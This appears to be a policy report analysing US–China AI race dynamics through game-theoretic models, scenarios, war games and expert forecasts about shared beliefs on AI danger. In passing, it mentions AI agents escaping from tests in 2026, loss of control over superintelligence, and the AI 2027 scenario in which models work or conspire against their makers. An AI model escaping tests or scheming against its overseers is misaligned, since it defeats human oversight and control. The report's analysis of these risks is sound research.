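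AI was most likely on the agenda because of Mythos and American alarm about it. Trade alone can't explain it, since the two governments worked out their trade truce in 2025, while the official AI talks had lapsed. The run of presidential meetings set the dates and favoured promises that were easy to announce, and China's wish to protect the truce gave it a reason to go along. This explanation is provisional until the archives open.

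A fourth summit in 2026 was still uncertain in early December. The Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty reported in *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) that Trump had told Fox News that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. On 4 December Trump told reporters only that China would be represented there in some way, according to the Greek news site Myportal. If officials set up the incident channel even though Xi stays away, it would be the first result of these talks achieved without a meeting of the two presidents. That would suggest that both governments want the channel for its own sake.

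## Mathematical models of AI races

Nobody outside the two governments knows how likely Trump or Xi thinks an AI disaster is. Modellers avoid this problem by assigning each player an estimate of the danger, and they can change one player's estimate while keeping everything else the same. In most models of AI races, both players have the same estimate, and each knows that the other has it. But several of the formulas still work when the estimates differ, so modellers can use them to calculate the effect of disagreement.

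### Knowing who is ahead

Most later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. All the teams agree about this risk, but the three versions of the model differ in what teams know about capability. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows everyone's.

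In one example, two teams are so hostile that each thinks a safe win by the other is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning from 50% to about 51%, but it would also lower the chance that its win is safe from 50% to 49%, so the team would gain nothing.

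If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can set its safety level only as high as its lead without risking being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2, for example, it can set safety at 0.2 and stay ahead even if the other team abandons safety altogether. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. It is also 67% if each team knows only its own capability. Knowing both capabilities raises the risk most when the teams are nearly level, because the leader then gives up almost all its safety.

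In 2024 Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager published a model of international technology races in which the more capable side does not always win. They found that making capabilities public can also reduce the danger, because rivals who learn that they are far apart in capability can be more careful. Whether openness helps therefore depends on how close the rivals are. However, the players in both this model and the 2016 model are uncertain only about capabilities and never disagree about the danger.

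### A frontrunner and a laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. The paper bases that figure on surveys of AI researchers, so it is not an estimate of what any government believes. The cost of losing control is *C* times the benefit of a safe win.

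A state will pause if it expects its rival to pause and

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − *e*⁻ᴮ)*q* − 1.

It will pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(*e*ᴮ − 1)*q* − 1.

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything). *q* is the state's chance of losing if both sides make the same choice. *B* measures how much racing helps against a rival that pauses, and equals 0.15 divided by the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Suppose the winner takes everything, the uncertainty is 0.2, and the frontrunner has a 60% chance of winning an equal contest.

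| | Lowest *C* at which it pauses if the rival pauses | Lowest *C* at which it pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| Laggard | 1.11 | 2.80 |

The laggard has to fear the disaster more than the frontrunner does before it will pause, because its best chance of getting ahead is to race while the frontrunner is paused.

The paper names four possible worlds. In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust they may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. In Subversion the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. The model uses one value of *C* for both states, and the paper leaves unequal beliefs to future work. But each state's thresholds depend only on its own *C*, so we can give the states different values of *C* as long as each knows the other's.

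| Frontrunner's *C* | Laggard's *C* | Resulting world |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3 | Trust |
| 1.3 | 1.0 | Preemption |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | Subversion |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | Safe Harmony |

When the laggard's estimate falls from 1.3 to 1.0, it races whatever the frontrunner does, and the frontrunner races in response. If the frontrunner's estimate then rises to 2.0, it pauses and the laggard races alone. If the laggard's estimate is 1.3 instead, both pause. In the race between A and B earlier in this report, the less worried state forced the other to race. Here a sufficiently worried frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, but the world is safe only if the laggard is worried enough to pause too.

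Second-order beliefs matter in the Trust world because each state's decision to pause depends on whether it expects the other to pause. When both states estimate *C* at 1.3, the frontrunner will pause if it thinks there is at least a 12% chance that the laggard will, but the laggard needs to be at least 76% sure that the frontrunner will. If the United States is ahead, China's doubts about an American pause are therefore a bigger obstacle to coordination than American doubts about China.

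The model is less suited to studying disagreement about how likely the disaster is. It uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by racing, so a state that thinks racing is safer must also think it gains less speed. If we separate the two and lower only the laggard's estimate of the danger, from 15% to 1%, its first threshold rises from 1.11 to about 31, meaning it would match the frontrunner's pause only if it thought the disaster was at least about 31 times as bad as a safe win is good.

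*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that a moratorium may be closer than people assume because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Its evidence includes open letters, American opinion polls, Biden's since-revoked executive order, the Bletchley Declaration and the new safety institutes. Most of it comes from the United States and its allies. If only the frontrunner is becoming more worried, the model could just as well predict Subversion.

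### Racing to save the world from the other side

A larger disaster always makes a pause more attractive in that model. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that the size of the disaster does not deter a race at all. Two players are each deciding whether to be the first to deploy an AGI worth *V*. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe, and otherwise both players lose *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

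- for the player that deploys: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*;
- for the player that waits: −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Each player prefers to go first whenever π*V* is more than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose *V* is 4, *I* is 1, *D* is 20 and π is 80%. A player that deploys expects to lose 1.8, and a player that lets its rival deploy expects to lose 4, so both would rush to deploy something they expect to be harmful. Tan calls the range of *V* for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 1.25 to 6.25. Doubling *D* to 40 raises the upper limit to 11.25, because the AGI must then be worth more before deployment is worthwhile in itself.

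This result depends on each player believing that its rival will certainly deploy if it waits. If neither player deployed, both would get 0. If a player thinks its rival will deploy with probability *p*, waiting has an average payoff of −4*p*, so going first is better only if *p* is above 45%. If *D* doubles, *p* has to be above 72.5%. A larger disaster therefore does discourage deployment when the rival might hold back. Tan acknowledges that in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation is stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. He attributes the difference to timing, since their players choose before the race begins and his are already in it.

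Unequal estimates of *D* would change nothing in Tan's basic model, because each player's own estimate cancels out. Unequal beliefs about whose AGI is safer have a large effect, which he calls the "Saviour's Trap". If a player thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with probability π₂, it prefers to go first when

π₁*V* + *D*(π₁ − π₂) > *I*.

The middle term is the "saviour premium", the harm a player thinks it prevents by deploying before a more careless rival. Suppose a government thinks its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70%. If *D* is 20, the premium is 2, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the government would deploy even a worthless AGI to stop its rival from deploying one. If it thought its rival's AGI was 90% likely to be safe, its own would have to be worth at least 3.75 before it wanted to deploy first, and a larger *D*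 would raise that minimum.

Both governments can fall into this trap at once, even if they agree completely about how much harm a disaster would do. Each would believe itself the more careful, although at most one can be right. Tan finds this reasoning among company leaders, including Amodei, Altman and Musk, who have justified building advanced AI partly on the grounds that others are careless. American accusations that Chinese developers strip the safeguards from copied models could lead Washington to reason in a similar way. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent promised could reduce the premium, unless it showed that one side really was careless.

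Tan also expects that a limited accident, or "warning shot", would do little to slow a race. The accident would raise both players' estimates of *D*, and these increases would cancel out. If each player thought it was safer than the other, the accident would speed the race up. The events of 2026 are some evidence against this, because American companies paused training after their agents escaped from tests. But the pauses were temporary, and neither government gave up the race.

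One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. With the numbers above, promising the loser 44% of the AGI's value would raise the value at which players rush to deploy from 1.25 to 11.25, which is also where deployment benefits the two players combined. This wouldn't require changing anyone's beliefs about safety. However, the loser would have to trust the winner to keep the promise, and a state with a decisive advantage could break it.

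### Seeing the other side stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can't immediately see each other stop developing a technology. They say the model may also apply to the United States and China. Each company's technology advances until the company stops for good. While either company is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits, and both know how large that risk is.

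If each company immediately sees when the other stops, and it is common knowledge that both are rational, the race ends at or before the point where a company tied with its rival would no longer gain from advancing, even if the rival stood still. A company that reaches this point can safely stop, because it knows that its rival will see it stop and then stop too.

A company may learn only after a delay that its rival has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example, a company's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 per period as its own technology advances and shrink at a rate of 0.25 as its rival's does. The companies discount future profits at a rate of 0.1, and disaster strikes on average after one period of racing. An endless race can sustain itself only if news of a stop takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive. Disaster would probably come long before that, so slow detection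 is a minor problem in this example as long as the companies trust each other to be rational.

Doubt about the rival is a bigger problem. Suppose each company thinks the other may be a "crazy" type that never stops, and news of a stop takes two periods on average to reach the other company.

| Chance that the rival is rational | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both companies race until disaster |
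| 9% to 17% | Rational companies either stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Stopping at once is still possible, and an endless race becomes less likely as trust grows |

If each company thinks the other is equally likely to be rational or crazy, the chance that two rational companies race forever is at most about 4%. The companies need so little trust because they have a great deal to lose.

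A sane government that saw less danger would behave like the crazy type. In this example, a company whose rival has stopped will still carry on if it puts the risk of disaster below 0.5 per period, when the true figure is 1. A rival that underestimates the danger by just over half is therefore as bad as an irrational one. On this reading, the percentages in the table are second-order beliefs, because they measure how confident each side is that the other sees enough danger to stop.

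Faster detection can make companies less willing to stop racing. Suppose each company puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%. If news of a rival's actions takes three periods on average to arrive, both can agree to stop on the same day. If it takes one period, each would rather keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes half a period, a company becomes willing to stop first, because a rational rival will soon follow. An inspection system that cuts the delay only from three periods to one could therefore break an agreement that worked without it.

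### Slowing down to the pace of safety research

The companies in *Racing to Ruin* cannot restart once they stop, but those in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed whenever they like. In the latter model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and there is a risk of disaster only while the more advanced company is ahead of that research. The companies can "pace" their work by advancing no faster than safety research does.

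Whether the companies pace themselves or race depends on how large the risk is. If safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, and a company's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own progress and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, the cutoffs are effective risks from racing of 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. Below 0.5, the companies can't sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable. Above 1, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

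Companies may also hide their progress for a while before they release a new model, which could let one race in secret and build a lead that its rival could never close. The table shows the longest delay before release that pacing can withstand if we add a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk whenever the leader is ahead of safety research.

| Risk per unit of time, as both companies see it | Longest delay that pacing can survive |
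|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | Any delay |

If the shared estimate of the risk rises from 0.6 to 0.9, pacing is possible with about seven times as much secrecy. Greater shared fear can therefore partly replace monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the delay and have a similar effect.

An agreement to pace works only if both companies are afraid of the risk. By racing, a company can secure at least the payoff it expects from a mutual race, whatever its rival does. If one company puts the risk at 0.4 and the other at 0.9, the first prefers even a mutual race to pacing, so it will break any agreement to pace indefinitely.

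Companies have a reason to race even when they agree completely about the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three American-style AI laboratories during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the laboratories compete, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a published scenario, so the results illustrate a mechanism rather than forecast an outcome.

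Gan then removes the contest for commercial leadership, while each laboratory still ignores the harm its speed does to the others. This closes more than 90% of the gap between the two chances of catastrophe, or 69% if competing laboratories face a 25% chance of catastrophe. So the contest remains a large part of the problem even when everyone agrees about the danger, though how large depends on how great they agree the danger is.

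In some versions of Gan's model, slowing the race only prolongs exposure to danger when the danger comes from using existing systems and the extra months produce too little safety knowledge. Two governments could therefore agree exactly on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about a slowdown, because only one expects the extra time to produce enough safety knowledge.

### How much each result depends on shared beliefs

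None of these models includes a player that gradually learns how dangerous the technology is. They can compare an alarmed state with a complacent one, but they can't show what happens if the complacent state becomes alarmed several years later, as Soviet leaders did about nuclear war. The models also treat each state or company as a single decision-maker.

| Model | Do the players share one estimate of the danger? | Does each know the other's estimate? | What happens if the estimates differ? |
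|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Yes | Yes, though they may not know capabilities | Not examined |
| Emery-Xu, Park and Trager | Yes | Yes, though they may not know capabilities | Not examined |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Yes | Yes | Large effect: a less worried laggard can turn a mutual pause into a race or a one-sided pause |
| Tan | Yes, except in the Saviour's Trap | Makes no difference, because each expects the other to deploy | No effect for the size of the disaster, large effect for whose AGI is safer |
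| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Yes | Yes, but either may doubt that the other is rational | Large effect: a player that sees too little danger never stops |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Yes | Yes, though progress may be hidden | Large effect: one player below the lower cutoff is enough to prevent lasting restraint |
| Gan | Yes | Yes | Not examined |

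## Scenarios, war games and forecasts of an AI race

Written scenarios and war games can include things that the equations in the last section leave out, such as a government changing its mind halfway through a race. But most still assume that the players know from the start what is at stake, and several of their conclusions change without that assumption.

### A trap for well-informed states

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, appeared the following month. They grant advocates of a race to AGI their two main assumptions, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage and that states are rational and know this. They argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is a mistake.

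The first danger is war. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping the fighting stays limited. Better security does not solve the problem, because a rival that can't keep pace by stealing the research may attack instead.

If the project survives, its owners may lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is in general, but a system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat its owner's. A lead that large would probably require extremely fast progress, which would leave little time for safety work. If the owners do keep control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

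Katzke and Futerman list three conditions, any one of which could let the United States race without a serious risk of war. First, it might mislead its rivals about its progress, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that such a large project could stay secret. Second, China might think its chance of winning was too good to risk an attack, but that would require a dangerously close race. Third, the rival might not have "woken up" to superintelligence. In that case, they argue, the United States would have no reason to race, because the argument for racing assumes that the rival is racing too.

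That reply works only if Washington knows that its rival is not pursuing superintelligence. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and it considers a decisive Chinese advantage as bad as losing control. Waiting then looks twice as risky as building, so the United States builds. If the real chance of a Chinese project were 2%, waiting would be much safer, but American officials would have to know that to choose it. A wrong second-order belief is therefore enough to make one country race alone. A government might also race because its rival was not racing, hoping to finish before the rival started.

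The paper represents the race with a small payoff table. The table makes sense only if the first number in each cell belongs to the player whose choices run across the top, which reverses the usual convention. On this reading, each state's payoffs are as follows.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Races | 2 | 1 |

This is a trust dilemma. The usual reading would swap the 0 and the 2, so a state would do better to hold back whatever the other did, and there would be no dilemma.

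If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to it and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. It should hold back if *p* is at least 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification can still work when it is far from perfect, because two states that both see a race as disastrous need only a little confidence in each other.

The argument depends mostly on the 10 in the table, which measures how much better joint restraint is than a race. A government that saw less danger might value joint restraint at 3, and it would then have to be at least 50% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it valued joint restraint at less than 2, it would race whatever it expected the rival to do. Katzke and Futerman chose their numbers only to illustrate the problem's structure, and they think political will is a bigger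 obstacle to a treaty than technology. They do not explain how two governments would come to share their view of the danger.

### What a losing state understands

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, by the same researchers as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, presents a model of how a race would unfold if governments failed to coordinate. In the model, the superpowers spend heavily on superintelligence, and the leader's advantage keeps growing once AI does most AI research. The race ends when one state gains a decisive advantage, the AI escapes human control, or a losing state attacks the leader and starts a major war.

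In the model, war breaks out if the leader's progress is visible or predictable enough for the others to realize that waiting will weaken their position. Smaller countries can do little except ally themselves with a superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager". Even if that superpower wins, nothing would protect them from it afterwards.

The losing state attacks in this model because it understands the leader's progress as the modellers do. The group's other paper, *The three main doctrines*, gives a reason to doubt that a state would share that understanding. It sorts expert opinion into three camps, and a government's response to a rival's lead would depend heavily on which camp it found convincing. The last column of the table is an inference from the doctrines.

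| Doctrine | What it predicts | What a losing state that believed it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | The first state to build superintelligence will control it and can overpower everyone else | Attack the leader's project or race harder |
| Extinction | Whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it | Try to stop the leader, and offer to stop as well |
| Replacement | AI will take over much human work but leave relations between states roughly as they are | Compete for markets and see no reason for war |

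A visible American lead would give Beijing a reason for war only if Beijing believed one of the first two doctrines. If it believed the third, it would see an ordinary commercial race and might not act until it was too late.

More evidence about AI's abilities would not settle all of this. People who hold the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether anyone can control it. After a series of astonishing American models, Chinese leaders could be convinced that superintelligence was coming and still not know whether to fear that the United States would win the race or that it would lose control of its AI. Both governments would then be alarmed, but they could be alarmed about different things, like Arden and Brovia in the first section.

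The paper acknowledges that the doctrines overlap. Many experts who expect the first developer to dominate also think there is a serious chance of losing control, and a government could just as easily hold both fears. Two of the paper's four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns for restrictions on superintelligence, and they want governments to coordinate before a consensus forms.

The paper quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision-makers had held vastly different ideas of what nuclear weapons could do. Deterrence did survive some disagreement. McNamara was unsure how many American deaths Soviet leaders thought they had to threaten, but tens of millions would have been enough to deter Washington. Deterrence would have been far less stable if one side had thought the weapons were merely large bombs. Opinions about AI differ much more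 than the ones McNamara had to worry about, ranging from the view that it is a useful product to the view that it could end the human species.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start with the same frightened rival in *Superintelligence Strategy* but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They expect the threat of sabotage, by cyberattack first and by strikes on data centres if that fails, to deter great powers from racing. The threatening state has to believe that superintelligence is possible and that a rival's project would ruin it, either by succeeding or by failing.

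In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones are true. He assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead and China does the sabotage.

| Claim | Estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to be almost completely disempowered if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% |
| China then sabotages American AI and delays it by at least six months | About 60% |
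| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

Delaney uses "disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party falls or that China stops being a great power. China might expect this because a small American lead could grow quickly once AI automated AI research. An American system that escaped control would be no better for China than one Washington controlled. China also has capable spies, and Delaney expects progress to take months or years, long enough for them to notice.

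Influential people in China appear more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, the United States could succeed while China is working on a different approach. Spies can also find out what a laboratory has built much more easily than anyone can forecast what an unprecedented technology will do to the world, and a government would need such a forecast to conclude from the spies' facts that it might be disempowered.

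A superintelligence might also fail to overcome China's nuclear deterrent. James Fearon makes this case in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect them from outside networks, while the attacker can never rehearse the strike under real conditions. Even if Fearon is right, Beijing may not be reassured. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack.

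Delaney's 70% is partly a forecast, because he expects awareness in Beijing to grow greatly in the coming years. If that did not happen and this estimate were 30%, the chance that all three claims hold would fall to about 11%. If the estimate were 100%, the chance would rise only to 36%, because deterrence could still fail at either of the next two steps.

Those steps depend on what each government thinks the other believes. China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. The United States is less likely to give way if it thinks China is bluffing, and Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little effect. He suggests that China could show it was serious by starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage. These would be costly signals in the sense used earlier, but any of them could start the war the threat was meant to prevent.

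Delaney also shows that some people might want to keep the two governments from sharing a fear. Anyone who prefers an American race to mutual sabotage should want Beijing to feel safe, while those who prefer sabotage should want China to worry more about superintelligence, and might even leave American laboratories open to Chinese spies. So it isn't always in a government's interest to convince its rival that a technology is dangerous, even when the danger is real.

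The same fear could lead to a treaty instead. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack American data centres would probably also limit its own AI if the United States slowed down. The first claim in his table therefore matters for a treaty as well as for deterrence, because if that claim is false, China has little reason either to threaten the United States or to bargain with it.

### Would faster progress make the danger clearer?

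Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. During that period, no government can tell how far its rivals have got, and states that can't tell tend to assume the worst, as Jervis argued about the security dilemma. Kreps concludes that a quick and fairly open transition to AGI could be safer than a long and murky one.

She also thinks AGI could help governments understand each other once it exists. Before imposing a blockade, for example, a government could use it to simulate how its rival would probably respond. Each country would keep its own system, but the systems could share some assumptions and ways of reporting results. On this view, the two sides would not have to trust each other's intentions as long as their simulations predicted similar consequences.

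This argument depends on openness at least as much as speed. Kreps assumes that governments can see how well each other's models perform and how much computing power goes into training them, even if the designs stay secret. She admits that a state might put itself at a disadvantage if it revealed its progress while its rival hid its own. A fast but secret race would shorten the period of uncertainty, but governments would be less able to judge each other's progress during it.

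Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger because it encourages developers to cut corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors did. By 2025, outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. If Brundage is right, faster development might leave governments with less of the careful testing they would need to form a shared view.

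The Cold War only partly supports Kreps's argument. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba to deep uncertainty between 1945 and 1962. But American and Soviet leaders had accepted by 1956 that a nuclear war would ruin both countries. When the Cuban crisis came six years later, they understood the weapon but were still unsure how far the other side would go.

Clarity could also cause a war. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the losing state attacks because it can see where the race is heading, so the visible progress that Kreps considers calming triggers the attack. An invented example shows how Kreps and the paper could both be right. A state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival's project will produce a decisive advantage, which would mean a loss of 100 for the state. An attack would be certain to stop the project.

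| Cost of attacking | Before the project's power is clear | After it is clear |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Waits, because the expected loss is only 30 | 30% chance of attack |
| 20 | Attacks, because the expected loss is 30 | 30% chance of attack |

The state attacks if it learns that the rival's project will succeed and holds back if it learns that it won't. If an attack would badly hurt the attacker, a state that is unsure holds back, so clarity puts peace at risk. If an attack would do the attacker little harm, a state that is unsure attacks, so clarity makes peace more likely. Between nuclear powers, an open attack would hurt the attacker very badly, which supports the pessimists' view that clarity endangers peace. A deniable cyberattack might do the attacker much less harm.

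Convincing evidence may also come too late, as *The three main doctrines* warns. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which would leave several years for diplomacy even if a race brought it much sooner. If AI research speeds up as sharply as the other authors expect, only months may separate convincing evidence from a system too powerful to stop.

### When governments wake up in scenarios

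A scenario's writer has to decide when each government becomes alarmed, and that decision can determine the ending. In *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, the Chinese leadership becomes alarmed in mid-2026. Chinese companies are short of chips and about six months behind. Hawks in the Party say it can no longer ignore the race, and China's leader orders Chinese AI research to be nationalized. The White House grasps how quickly AI has begun to improve itself about a year later, in August 2027. Loss of control becomes a public scandal only that October, after a whistleblower leaks evidence that the leading American model may be working against its makers.

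In this story, Beijing starts to fear its rival more than a year before fear of the technology becomes a major political issue in Washington. That order is plausible and resembles what happened with the atomic bomb. But the dates come from the plot and from a forecast of how fast AI would improve, because the scenario has no theory of how long a government takes to change its mind. Mid-2026 passed without any public sign that China had nationalized its AI research. Washington and Beijing make a deal in both endings, but only after AIs far cleverer than the negotiators have begun to advise both sides. In one ending, those AIs are conspiring against both governments.

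A single story can't show how much depends on the date of the alarm, but a set of stories does somewhat better. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses expert consultation and a systematic combination of uncertain factors to develop five scenarios for the coming decades: Plateau, Big AI, Arms Race, Diplomacy and Takeoff. "Arms Race" describes competition between the United States and China, and "Diplomacy" describes international cooperation.

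The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* then looks for policies that would work well in all five, and lists twenty. Two governments that can't agree about the future could do the same, by looking for measures that each would want on its own view. For example, Delaney recommends research into verification both to people who want to deter an American race and to people who want the United States to win one, since either group might later need to enforce a limit.

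### Forty-three games

In principle, war games let the players decide when to be alarmed. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what its organizers learned from almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

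Two teams usually play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses how to divide its research effort and takes up to two other actions, such as passing a law, recruiting scientists or hacking a rival. It can keep these actions secret. All the teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and a facilitator decides what happens. A diagram of future technologies shows what research can lead to. Systems at the most advanced stage would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deploys one, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

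Races developed in most games. In quite a few, the side that was behind in AI attacked the side that was ahead to stop it, often by hacking its laboratories. When players portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically, the race often ended in last-minute negotiations, which usually failed. Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. In those games, the facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would keep its word, and usually at least one team with a large research programme did not.

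The best results came when players recognized the size of the problem early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification. Even then, the world could still end on a roll of the dice. Early recognition also faded in some games, so a gap in beliefs can reopen after it has closed. Governments that had acted firmly on safety turned to other matters in later turns, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that only an accident would have regained their attention.

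Some attacks did follow from disagreements about safety. When American companies raced each other and neglected precautions, the Chinese team sometimes responded by starting a fight, because it took the danger more seriously or feared for its national security. In the earlier numerical race between A and B, the more worried state could only join in or hold back, but real governments can also attack.

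In their games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that building up conventional military power could be less destabilizing than building up cyber power, perhaps because armies usually grow in public. That supports Kreps's point about hidden capabilities, although the players may also have thought a cyberattack broke fewer taboos than a conventional attack.

These findings are weaker than the number of games suggests. They come from the recollections of three facilitators, who had also designed the game, judged the players' moves and co-written the paper. Facilitators filled in written reports for only 17 of the 43 games. They also compared experiences regularly, so their impressions are not independent.

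The choice of players is a bigger problem for the question of shared belief. Most came from groups already interested in AI strategy or AI risk. Excluding the eight online games, at least half took place in Britain or the United States, and none of the listed locations is in China. The people playing Chinese leaders therefore often started with Western ideas about where AI was heading, and the diagram of future technologies showed everyone that something revolutionary was possible. This would have made it hard to represent a Chinese government that thought superintelligence was an American fantasy.

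Katzke and Futerman cite an earlier version of the paper as evidence that a state losing the race might attack. The paper shows that informed players often see the logic of attacking. But the game gives every team the knowledge that Katzke and Futerman assume states have, so it can't show whether a real government would acquire it in time.

### Specialists disagree too

Governments that asked experts when to worry would get very different answers. In essays published in the same collection in September 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, now little more than a year away, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

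Part of the gap comes from definitions. Kreps meant a system that could reason and plan on its own across many fields, while Brundage left robotics out of his forecast and avoided relying on the term AGI. But the two specialists could read the same published results, and their dates were still at least thirteen years apart. Their disagreement seems to come more from different starting assumptions than from a shortage of facts, so two governments could share all their benchmark scores and still disagree.

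Opinion on when AGI will arrive has moved towards earlier dates but remains divided. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues wrote that by October 2026 many people expected AGI within a decade and a few maintained that it had already arrived. Waiting for experts to agree is a poor policy when some think a technology is already here and others think it is decades away.

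They disagree just as widely about the danger. *The three main doctrines* reproduces estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, put it at 0%, Amodei at 10–25% and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, at 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the first to study the problem, put it above 95%. The estimates date from different years and do not all cover the same events; Amodei's, for instance, includes deliberate misuse. Still, the range is wide enough that a government could find a famous expert to support almost any policy it already preferred.

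Rivals may find it no easier to agree on military forecasts. Rendall and colleagues expect them to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, partly because tests of AI's abilities are unreliable. Each side might then enter a war thinking it would probably win.

Forecasting a US–China agreement means forecasting beliefs as well as technology. Delaney gives a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will slow American AI. His forecast is a partial example because he separately estimates what China will expect. But the slowdown he predicts could happen with or without a treaty, and he does not separately estimate whether Washington will fear its own technology, a fear that would make a slowdown easier to accept.

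The chance of an agreement based on shared fear depends on how closely the two governments' beliefs are linked. Suppose each has a 50% chance of becoming seriously worried about loss of control by 2030. If they decide independently, there is a 25% chance that both will be worried. If the same events always persuade both, the chance is 50%, and if every event that worries one reassures the other, it is zero. Two forecasters could agree about each government and still disagree widely about the chance of a treaty. American and Chinese reactions to Mythos differed in 2026, which is a reason not to assume a close link.
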